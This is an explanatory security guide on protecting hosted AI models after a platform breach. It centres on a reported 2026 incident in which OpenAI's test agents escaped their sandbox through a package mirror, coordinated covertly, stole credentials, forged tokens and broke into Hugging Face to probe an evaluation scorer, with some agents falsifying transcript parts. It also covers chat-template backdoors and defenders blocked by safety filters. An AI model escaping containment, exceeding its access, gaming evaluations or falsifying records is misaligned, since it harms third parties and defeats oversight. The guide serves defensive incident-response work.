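# Protecting AI models after a breach at a model-hosting platform: safeguards and a lab's security response

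## What labs keep on model-hosting platforms and what an intruder could alter or take

A model-hosting platform is an outside service that stores and distributes AI models, datasets and small applications. AI labs use these platforms to publish finished models, download other people's models and data, and sometimes store private files. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest platform for open-weight models (models whose files anyone may download). The effect of such a breach on a lab depends on which files the lab had on the platform, whether the intruder could change them or only read them, and what the lab had been downloading.

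Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million apps, according to its *Hub documentation*. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the same figure for models but only 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. He also reported more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies. The documentation is undated, so the figures may differ because the platform grew or because the two sources count differently.

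Huang announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. In October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulatory clearance and was planned to close in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). For now, Hugging Face is still a separate company, and a lab has to take its questions about a breach there. If the deal closes, the platform will be owned by one of its biggest publishers. Huang says Nvidia has released more than 500 models on it.

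### The parts of a hosted model

Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. Most of the repository's size comes from the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that largely determine its behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A lab saves many checkpoints while training a model and may release only one.

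The other files are tiny compared with the weights. In one small language model's repository on Hugging Face, the weights take up 1.98 GB, the chat template 2.51 kB and the configuration 687 bytes. But the weights are of little use without the other files. vLLM's *huggingface integration* describes a typical case, in which vLLM, a program for running models, reads the configuration, the tokenizer and the weights from the platform or a local folder before it can start.

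The configuration is a short text file that describes the model's architecture. Loading software reads the model type from this file and selects the matching code, as *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) explains. The tokenizer converts text into tokens, the numbered fragments a language model operates on, and converts the model's output back into text. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists three things every model needs: a configuration, the model itself, and a preprocessing component such as a tokenizer. Models for images or sound have their own equivalents of the tokenizer.

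The chat template turns a conversation into one long sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. A chat model needs these markers because it only continues a sequence of tokens and has no separate channel for the user's words and its own. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of instruction markers around the user's message, and the other uses a marker at the start of each turn to identify the speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

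Because the template shapes every input, an intruder can alter a model's behaviour without touching its weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the templates of eighteen models. Average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the input contained a chosen phrase, with no measurable decline otherwise. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. A lab's checks after a breach therefore have to cover the template as well as the weights. The researchers used a format that packs both into a single file, so comparing the whole file with the original would reveal the change. Where the template is a separate file, as in the small model's repository described above, checking only the weights file would miss it.

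Some repositories also contain program code. A lab with an unusual architecture may include Python files that define it, and the loading software downloads and runs those files if the user allows it. A changed template affects what the model outputs, but changed code can also act on the machine that loads the model and reach whatever that machine can reach. The format of the weights matters too. vLLM's developers recommend safetensors, partly because loading weights in that format cannot run arbitrary code. A lab can load files it is less sure of in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for running untrusted code or AI agents.

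### What post-training adds

Training usually starts with pretraining on a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, for example by training it further on conversations. Post-training artefacts are what a lab makes or uses in this stage:

- fine-tuned checkpoints, which are copies of the weights after further training
- adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model
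- preference data, which records which of several answers people or other models judged better
- reward models, which learn from such judgements to score new answers
- task environments, in which a model practises work such as programming, often inside a sandbox
- graders, the programs or models that mark the results

These files need as much protection as the finished model. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, so if an intruder changes a grader to reward the wrong behaviour, the lab will train that behaviour into the next set of weights. Those weights will look genuine because they come from the lab's own machines.

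### Private storage and access tokens

Hugging Face also markets itself to teams for private work. A lab can create private datasets there and group its staff's accounts into an organisation, whose administrators decide who can read or change what. The lab can also store container images, which package an application with the software it depends on, and use storage buckets, which Hugging Face recommends for training checkpoints, logs and intermediate files.

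Unlike repositories, buckets keep no version history, so an altered checkpoint would replace the old one. In a repository, a lab can look up when a file changed and compare it with the earlier version, but an intruder who controlled the servers holding that history might be able to falsify it. A lab therefore needs a known-good copy that it checked before the breach and that the intruder could not reach.

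Programs reach all this storage with access tokens, which are strings that let whoever holds them act as an account or service. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a read token opens every repository that its owner can read, including private ones belonging to the owner's organisation. A write token also permits changes wherever the owner can make them. A fine-grained token covers only selected resources, such as a single model. Anyone who obtains a leaked token can use its rights on private repositories until the owner replaces it.

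The value of a stolen token depends almost entirely on what it gives access to. A fine-grained token that can only read one public model is almost no use to a thief, but a write token from someone with broad rights in a lab's organisation could expose the lab's private work and put its public releases at risk.

### Three ways a breach can harm a lab

An intruder with write access to the repository where a lab publishes an open-weight model could alter the release, for example by replacing its chat template. Everyone who downloaded the model from then on would receive the altered version under the lab's name. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps in the July intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

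A lab in this position can compare the hosted files with its own original and upload clean ones. It cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and those spread quickly. Fogel and colleagues describe how labs typically release full-size weights, which volunteers then compress and republish for people with ordinary hardware. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million files in one popular format for such versions, in about 180,000 repositories. Replacing the files on the lab's own page does not fix compressed versions made from the altered files, so much of the work is finding out when the alteration began and warning the people who downloaded the model after that.

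**A lab can download altered files.** Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this risk on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face and identified them by author and model name. Hugging Face let new users register the names of deleted accounts, so a familiar name could come to point to a stranger's files. The researchers uploaded their own models under such names, the cloud services deployed them, and the researchers gained access to the environments in which the models ran.

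Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by reusable names. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses without breaking into Hugging Face. Some potential victims had never dealt with Hugging Face directly because they got their models from a cloud company's catalogue.

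Here the lab has no original to compare against. It has to find out which version it received, which machines loaded it and which credentials those machines held. If it used the download in training, it also has to trace every resulting model. Deleting the file would not undo its effects on those machines, credentials or models. Datasets carry the same risk as models. The July intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines.

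**The lab's private files or credentials are stolen.** The July intruder reached a limited set of Hugging Face's own internal datasets and several of its service credentials. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intruder had also reached partner or customer data. A lab with private repositories would have had to plan for that possibility in the meantime.

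Theft is harder to notice than tampering because copying a file doesn't change it. Comparing the file with a known-good copy won't reveal the theft, so any evidence will be in the access records. Theft can also be harder to undo. A lab can cancel and replace a stolen token within minutes, but it has no way to disable a stolen checkpoint. Speed therefore matters most with credentials, because a thief can use them to alter the lab's releases or plant something in a repository from which the lab's own machines download.

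### Open-weight and unreleased models

An intruder gains nothing by copying a published open-weight model, because its weights are already public. But if the intruder alters the model, the change may reach thousands of users who trust the lab's name.

An intruder can copy an unreleased model as well as tamper with it. Anyone who has the weights and the small files that accompany them can run the model on their own hardware, where the lab can't monitor it or enforce its usage rules. They can also train it further, including to remove its refusals. A lab that publishes a model's weights may still keep its preference data, reward models and graders private, so those files can still leak.

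The table compares the main assets across three kinds of loss. A file loses secrecy when someone reads or copies it without permission, integrity when someone changes it without permission, and availability when the lab cannot access it.

| Asset | Loss of secrecy | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published open-weight model | None; it is already public | Severe; users receive an altered model under the lab's name | Limited if the lab has its own copy |
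| Unreleased checkpoint | Severe and permanent | Severe; the change may carry over into the release | Severe if it is the only copy |
| Preference data, reward models, task environments and graders | Serious; they reveal how the lab trains its models | Severe; later models learn from the altered version | Training stops or waits |
| Private datasets | Serious, more so if they contain personal data | Serious; models trained on them may learn the change | Depends on other copies |
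| Access tokens | Severe until the lab replaces them | Minor; an altered token usually just stops working | Automated uploads and downloads fail |
| Outside models and datasets | Usually none | Severe; they may run code inside the lab or affect its models | New deployments and training runs may fail |

Relying on a platform for model availability limits what a lab can do in an emergency. If a team fetches a model from the platform every time it starts a service, it cannot cut the connection after a breach without taking down its own products. Unit 42 recommends that organisations scan and verify models for sensitive or production use, then copy them into storage they control. A lab that has done this can stop downloading from the platform for as long as an investigation takes.

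## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the company's test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a long series of actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI had not intended the attack and did not connect it with its own agents until a week after it ended. The details came out over six weeks, and the published accounts still differ on some points that matter to anyone with models on the platform.

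### How the story came out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out, but it did not know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel some credentials.

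OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. By matching these logs with its own records, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to the summary reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of those actions failed. She also covered OpenAI's 28 July update, which said that the models had got into four accounts on four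 publicly available services.

Hugging Face then corrected parts of its timeline. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the changes. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. The company also softened its description of five customer datasets that the agents had opened, and now says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the test the agents were taking.

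Two more reports appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They studied the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Information about what happened on Hugging Face's servers therefore comes mainly from the two companies involved, although both had help from outside security specialists.

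### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of outside software. From 8 July, agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in Artifactory, the product OpenAI used to run the mirror.

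The agents also used the mirror to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part.

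Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after analysing about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. But the agents wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents were looking for evaluation material, which labs tend to keep private.

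The break-in began on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face. The dataset caused a worker, one of the programs that process uploaded datasets, to return its own settings, including credentials. That afternoon a second flaw let an agent run commands on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

From there they reached Hugging Face's clusters, groups of servers managed as one system. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The biggest step came at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, when one stolen credential gave them access to several clusters at once, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. About 44% of the recovered actions took place that day.

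noze reports that at 21:23 that evening, before the clusters opened, agents used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network. Early on 13 July they downloaded four private code repositories through that network. The last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC that day, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

### What the agents read and changed

The table combines OpenAI's report with what Schneier and noze relay from Hugging Face's timeline.

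| Asset at Hugging Face | What the agents read or copied | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and apps | Already public | No evidence of tampering |
| Customers' private datasets | Five, apparently connected with the test | No change reported |
| Internal database of the dataset service | Some records; no sign of bulk copying | No writes found |
| Private source code | Four repositories | One repository modified; the change never reached production |
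| Credentials | Keys for cloud services, the private network, code hosting and staff messaging | Agents forged new tokens with a stolen signing key |
| Servers and clusters | Settings, secrets and network details | Agents started their own programs, some with full control of the host machine |
| Published container images and packages | Already public | None; files matched the expected hashes |

The figure of five datasets covers only customer content. Dubach points out that it is easily mistaken for the reach of the whole intrusion, which extended to Hugging Face's own code, secrets and internal systems. The customer content included a large private file (731 MB), which OpenAI says agents downloaded from a user's account with a forged token.

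The agents also put some private data in public places. One agent encrypted a private 16 MB archive and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. A customer whose data the agents touched would therefore need to find out where the copies went, as well as who read the original.

The agents came closest to tampering with the platform itself on 13 July. They used a stolen key to modify one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and open a draft pull request, a proposal to change the main code. They also triggered the repository's automated build process, which sent a signal out over the network. The pull request was closed without being merged, and nothing from it reached a release or the production systems. If a malicious change had gone through, it could have affected software that Hugging Face uses to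 run its service.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) credits a rule that stopped altered build scripts from running. The agents had real permission to write to the code, and they used it, so the protection came from a check at a later stage.

According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, but OpenAI's report, published a month after the timeline, describes a modified repository and a branch that no longer exists. Dubach and trackr.live give a narrower version of Hugging Face's finding, that no unauthorised change *shipped*. This version is compatible with OpenAI's report and is probably safer to rely on.

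### What "no evidence of tampering" covers

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, its accompanying files or the process that produces it. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps.

The statement about images and packages is the stronger one because Hugging Face compared them with their expected hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes. If the list of expected hashes is trustworthy, a match shows that the file has not changed.

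The disclosure gives no such method for checking the public models for changes, and it does not say how many of its millions of repositories Hugging Face examined. Later summaries dropped this distinction. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, for example, stated as fact that nobody had tampered with any public model, dataset or app.

A platform would struggle to prove that unqualified statement. Publishers regularly update their repositories, and a change made with a stolen but valid token can look like an ordinary update. Often only the publisher knows which changes it meant to make.

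The agents had ways to alter models on the platform. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the tokens on the message board. If a lab's token was among them, the agents could have altered that lab's public models without breaching Hugging Face's servers.

The agents also stole a signing key, a secret used to produce signatures or tokens that other systems accept as genuine, so they could issue themselves new tokens. trackr.live cautions that a service can still refuse a correctly signed token, for instance because the account it names lacks the right permission. Hugging Face established that the forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried. OpenAI's report describes one that gave read access to the platform's internal file storage, but read access alone doesn't allow someone to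 replace files.

Agents wrote to some public datasets, using them to pass commands and stolen data back and forth. In one case, an agent repurposed an existing public dataset repository to hold private data, and OpenAI does not say who owned the repository. Because some public files did change, Hugging Face's finding must mean that it saw no harmful changes to other people's published work.

The records also have limits. The 17,600 actions are those that Hugging Face could recover, and its findings about the database apply to the machines it examined. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so investigators could find only a quarter of the stolen secrets with a simple search of the logs that they found after decoding it. On OpenAI's side, Wijk and colleagues say that their data missed a small fraction of the activity. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had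 parts that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale.

The agents probably did not tamper widely with public models, because altering a stranger's model would not have helped them pass the test. They also seem to have been fairly careful. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agent made a destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

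But agents did tamper when it served their purpose. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted container image in the package mirror's store with one they controlled, to try to get a test machine to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. An agent could have done the same to a model on Hugging Face if it had seen some advantage in changing it.

For a lab's own releases, a comparison with its known-good copy gives a much firmer answer than the platform's general finding.

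### Use of Hugging Face accounts before July

A September 2026 claim that OpenAI's agents had been using Hugging Face accounts since May is consistent with what OpenAI reported in August. The accounts belonged to Hugging Face users whose access tokens were exposed on the internet, so the agents could use them without breaking into Hugging Face.

On 13 May an agent in a training run needed a missing file and used one of these tokens to look for it on the platform. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up small applications that relayed the agents' internet traffic. They also requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets.

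OpenAI says that the activity of 26 May happened in an unrelated research project, and that it has no evidence connecting that activity with the July intrusion. The agents were using people's accounts about two months before they broke into the platform's own servers, but the earlier use was not necessarily the start of the same attack.

According to OpenAI's list of events, an agent added a file to a repository associated with a particular user's account at 20:04 UTC on 26 May. The first confirmed request to create a repository came eleven minutes later, so the file may have gone into one that already existed, which would matter to publishers. OpenAI does not name the account or say whether the repository was public.

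Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, so it leaves out these earlier writes. A lab that reviews its account only for the days of the July intrusion would miss them too, and would do better to look back at least to early May.

### Which controls failed

The first failure at Hugging Face was in the software that processes datasets, which treated some content supplied by strangers as instructions. The software checked outside web addresses, but that check did not protect files on the worker. Any platform that automatically opens uploaded files faces this danger, because an attacker needs only an ordinary account to upload one.

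After that, the agents mostly relied on overly broad permissions. A worker could obtain the identity of the server it ran on and use it to request further credentials. A storage component had permission to start programs anywhere in its cluster. One administrator credential worked on several clusters because of a setup error. Once the agents had administrator access, they could read the store that held the signing key.

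A single stolen key let the agents see 181 devices enrolled in the private network, according to noze. Tailscale, which supplied the network software, has said that safer defaults and a different way of identifying machines could have reduced the risk.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the attack as it happened. The system linked some of these signals but did not raise their priority or alert the on-call staff. Dubach reports that other controls blocked 84 operations against the company's stores of credentials and keys, although the agents still read one object containing 136 keys.

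OpenAI's main failure was the package mirror. Its network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent got out through the mirror, which had its own internet access. The mirror also connected agents that were supposed to be isolated, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Because OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for the test, it depended heavily on the network to contain them.

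OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In early July the agents overloaded the mirror and caused an outage, and the investigation showed they had compromised it. By 6 July, OpenAI had cleared the message board and patched the vulnerability the agents were using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents built a new message board by a different method and regained internet access.

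## The first day: finding what is exposed and containing it

Most labs that used Hugging Face learned of the July intrusion from the company's disclosure on 16 July, three days after the agents' last recovered action. Hugging Face advised users to replace any access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and said it would contact affected parties directly.

A lab in that position can't undo copying that has already happened, but on the first day it can keep the damage from growing and save the records needed to determine its extent. These aims often conflict. Shutting down a machine stops whatever the intruder is running on it, but it also erases the machine's memory, which may hold the best evidence.

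### Naming a lead and listing what is exposed

The lab should first name one incident lead who can order systems disconnected without calling a meeting. Someone with that authority has to be reachable at all hours. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the alert that eventually led OpenAI to its own agents came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

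The lead also needs to know what staff have already found. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders noticed that agents were using the package mirror as an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about this more than a week later. The company's new response plan will specify who decides on pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying others and restoring service.

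From the start, the lead should keep a timestamped record of everything the responders do. Without it, investigators will struggle to tell the responders' logins and deletions from the intruder's.

The next job is an exposure inventory, a list of everything that connects the lab to the platform.

| What to list | What to record | What labs easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and organisations | Who can read, write or administer | Former staff; personal accounts with access to the lab's repositories |
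| Repositories and storage buckets | Public or private; where the known-good copy is | Buckets, which keep no version history |
| Hosted applications | Secrets in their settings | Old demos that nobody maintains |
| Access tokens | Owner, rights, last use and every place that holds a copy | Copies in scripts, notebooks and public files |
| Automated jobs | What they upload or download, and which other credentials their machines hold | Services that fetch a model each time they start |
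| The lab's own AI agents | Whether they can reach the platform, and how | Indirect routes, such as a package mirror |

The list should include hosted applications because they may have been exposed before. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that in 2024 Hugging Face suspected someone had accessed secrets stored in some of its users' applications. The lab should also search public files for its own tokens, since the July agents found 14 working tokens in a public dataset.

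A lab might not think to list its own agents as possible attackers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, three days before it found evidence that its own models were involved. Gadi Evron, who edited guidance on the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, says one of the main lessons is that an organization needs to consider itself as the potential attacker.

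The platform's account pages show only some of what is exposed, and the lab can find more by searching its code, its stores of secrets and its egress logs, which record the machines that have sent data to the platform. A rough list after an hour is more useful than a complete one the next day, because any job missing from the list may still be running. Some entries will turn up late. For instance, OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that all workloads using the family of research models behind the attack were shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more little-used checkpoint.

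Making the list barely disturbs the evidence, but the platform may remove a token's entry once the token is revoked. The lab should therefore save each token's details, including its last use, before revoking it.

### Ranking the exposures of an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Alder has one open-weight model on the platform. It also keeps a private evaluation set there, with questions and answers for testing its models. Every night at 02:00, a job downloads outside datasets to Alder's training cluster. At 15:00 one day, the platform announces a breach.

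While taking inventory, Alder finds that an engineer set up the nightly job with the same write token that Alder uses to publish its model, although the job only needs read access. Anyone who has copied the token from the download machine can therefore replace the public release.

Alder ranks its exposures by how much worse each could become before morning.

| Rank | Exposure | What could still get worse | First action | What to save first |
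|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nightly downloads | Altered files could reach machines that hold other credentials | Cancel the 02:00 run | Recent downloads, their hashes and the job's logs |
| 2 | Open-weight release | More people could download an altered model | Revoke the write token and compare every file with the known-good copy | The files now on the platform and their change history |
| 3 | Private evaluation set | An intruder who has not yet copied it still could | Close access and treat the set as possibly leaked | Access records |

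Alder should stop the downloads first, even though it has no evidence that anyone altered the datasets. Cancelling a run loses one night's data, while cleaning a training cluster could take weeks. Alder can check its release quickly by comparing it with a known-good copy. If the files differ, it should save the altered ones before replacing them, since they may be the only evidence of what the intruder wanted the model to do.

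In the actual July intrusion, this ranking would have put evaluation material, the main target, last. Alder cannot know that on the first afternoon, so it makes sense to start with the harm that can spread. But a low rank doesn't mean theft is unlikely. Until the access records suggest otherwise, Alder should not rely on the evaluation set to compare models, because a model exposed to the answers will score too high.

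The download machine would have posed no threat to the release if its token could only read the datasets the machine needed. Alder would still have to check the release, because the intruder may have had other ways to change it.

### Freezing and preserving

Alder now stops all automatic publishing and downloads, not just the ones at the top of its ranking. It has little reason to delay, since it can restart the jobs later and stopping them destroys almost no evidence. It should leave the downloaded files where they are, though, because they show what the lab received, which may differ from what the platform holds now.

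Before anyone cuts the connection to the platform, Alder should switch any service that loads a model from there at startup to a copy in Alder's own storage. It should also check that an intruder can't reach its known-good copies. In July, the security company Sysdig described ransomware that targets trained AI models on company networks, and some of those models may have no backup (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

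The lab should save its logs at the same time as the freeze, because many systems delete old entries automatically. It should copy its account activity, repository histories, job logs, egress logs and cloud access records to storage that none of the accounts on its inventory can reach.

If a machine may be compromised, responders should usually disconnect it from the network, copy its memory and disk, and only then wipe it. Disconnecting it stops most of the harm without erasing anything. If they can't disconnect it quickly and the intruder is using it to reach other systems, they should shut it down, even though this erases its memory.

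In July, both companies depended on evidence that a hasty clean-up could have destroyed. OpenAI preserved the files in the agents' outside storage account, and Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs while still working to stop the intrusion, according to the summary that Schneier reprinted.

### OpenAI's containment on 19 and 20 July

The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity by accounts associated with OpenAI's package mirror. At the time, OpenAI had no indication that the activity was connected with Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline shows how much the agents did before responders began to stop them.

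| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server in the mirror's cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the mirror |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
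| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete that administrator account |

About five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, and the most serious events in the table happened in that time. Responders had reason to investigate before stopping the runs for good, since a single odd account can have an innocent cause, but they could have paused the runs with little disruption while they investigated. When an intruder works as fast as these agents did, a lab should isolate the suspect activity before working out what it means.

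In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods that the models had created (a pod is a small group of programs that a cluster runs as one unit). They also disabled 311 repositories on the package mirror that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the servers it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole affected cluster, along with its database and storage.

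Responders also closed the routes out of the research environment. They blocked the hacking test from running, cut the environment's access to the mirror and at first denied all its workloads outbound network access. They later removed the mirror from the environment completely. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its public statement that its stricter controls would slow research.

Matching credentials linked the two companies' investigations on 20 July. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package mirror and the same outside storage account, which also pointed to a connection.

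When a lab first writes to the platform to ask whether its data is affected, it could also send the network names and addresses its systems use. The platform could then search its records for matches, which a question about data alone would not prompt it to do. If OpenAI had sent these details on 17 July, and Hugging Face had already found the mirror's name by then, the companies might have made the connection before the agents' activity of 19 July.

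### Analysing the logs with a local model

Hugging Face ran AI agents over its log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The list of credentials was probably the most urgent result, because responders can't replace a stolen key until they know about it.

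Hugging Face's first attempt at the analysis failed because safety filters blocked its requests. It had sent real attack commands and malicious code to leading AI models through their developers' online services. Hugging Face did not say which models these were, but Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* names Opus and Fable, two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic had acknowledged on 30 June that it deliberately set its filters to block some probably harmless requests, as The Stack reported. Filters this strict make the model harder to misuse for an attack, but they can also block defenders, whose requests can contain the same malicious code as an attacker's.

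Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attack data, and any credentials it contained, inside the company.

The refusals soon led to a policy dispute. According to Forlini, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the safeguards had impaired defence. Hugging Face was more cautious, saying in its disclosure that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that open models let defenders work without asking anyone's permission. He has a commercial interest in that view, though the refusals did hinder defenders.

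Defenders could already apply for fewer restrictions on their use of AI models. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* recommends two programmes, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which relax refusals for approved defensive work such as analysing malware. Some applicants report approval within a business day. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the breach and encouraged other defenders to apply.

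This is a good reason to apply early. But one business day is still longer than the hours Hugging Face needed for its analysis, and the wait would be much longer if the breach happened on a Friday night. Approval also may not cover everything. WWT says both programmes still block some categories for everyone, including command and control, the methods an intruder uses to direct compromised machines. Hugging Face's logs were full of such material, and it is unclear whether an approved account could have processed all of it. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, argues in a piece for SANS, a security training organisation, that only a tested model counts as a fallback.

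The security company LRQA also objects that there is no evidence that ordinary forensic methods could not have handled the compromise. This is fair, because Hugging Face showed that a language model worked but did not show that one was necessary. Hugging Face argues that the model saved time, and Evron's notes suggest that the response would have taken weeks without coding agents. Both estimates come from Hugging Face or its briefing, and nobody appears to have timed a conventional analysis of the same logs. A lab should therefore keep its conventional tools and forensic staff, and add a model to help them work faster.

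The preparation takes some care:

- The lab needs the fallback model in its own storage before the breach, because the obvious place to download one is the platform that has just been compromised.
- It should test the model on real malicious code, as the SANS Internet Storm Center recommends for any AI tool in a response plan. Open-weight models can refuse requests too, and WWT warns that some attackers now put text in their malware to trigger refusals.
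- It should reserve computing power and money. Evron advises setting aside a budget for the model's use during an incident.
- It should run the model in a sandbox without internet access, since the logs will contain text that an attacker wrote.
- It should confirm that it may legally use the model. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

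An AI lab may prefer to use one of its own models without the usual filters. That could work well when the intruder is an outsider, but in July the intruders were a lab's own models. A lab that has not yet ruled out its own models as the intruders should have an unrelated model check the results.

People also need to check the model's conclusions. The agents left incoherent text in the logs and pieces of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Where responders couldn't tell test code from a real rootkit, they rebuilt the system. They rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. Rebuilding a machine is often faster than proving it is clean, and responders can still study a saved copy of its disk afterwards.

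### How containment fails

OpenAI's earlier containment, after the package mirror's outage, lasted less than two days. Responders brought a rebuilt mirror online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, but by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same software.

The responders had fixed the first flaw, but the agents could still reach the rebuilt mirror, which still had its own internet access. Alder would make a similar mistake if it rebuilt its download machine from a clean image and then gave it another write token. Before putting a rebuilt service back, a lab should assume that an intruder will find a new flaw in it, and should work out what the intruder could then reach.

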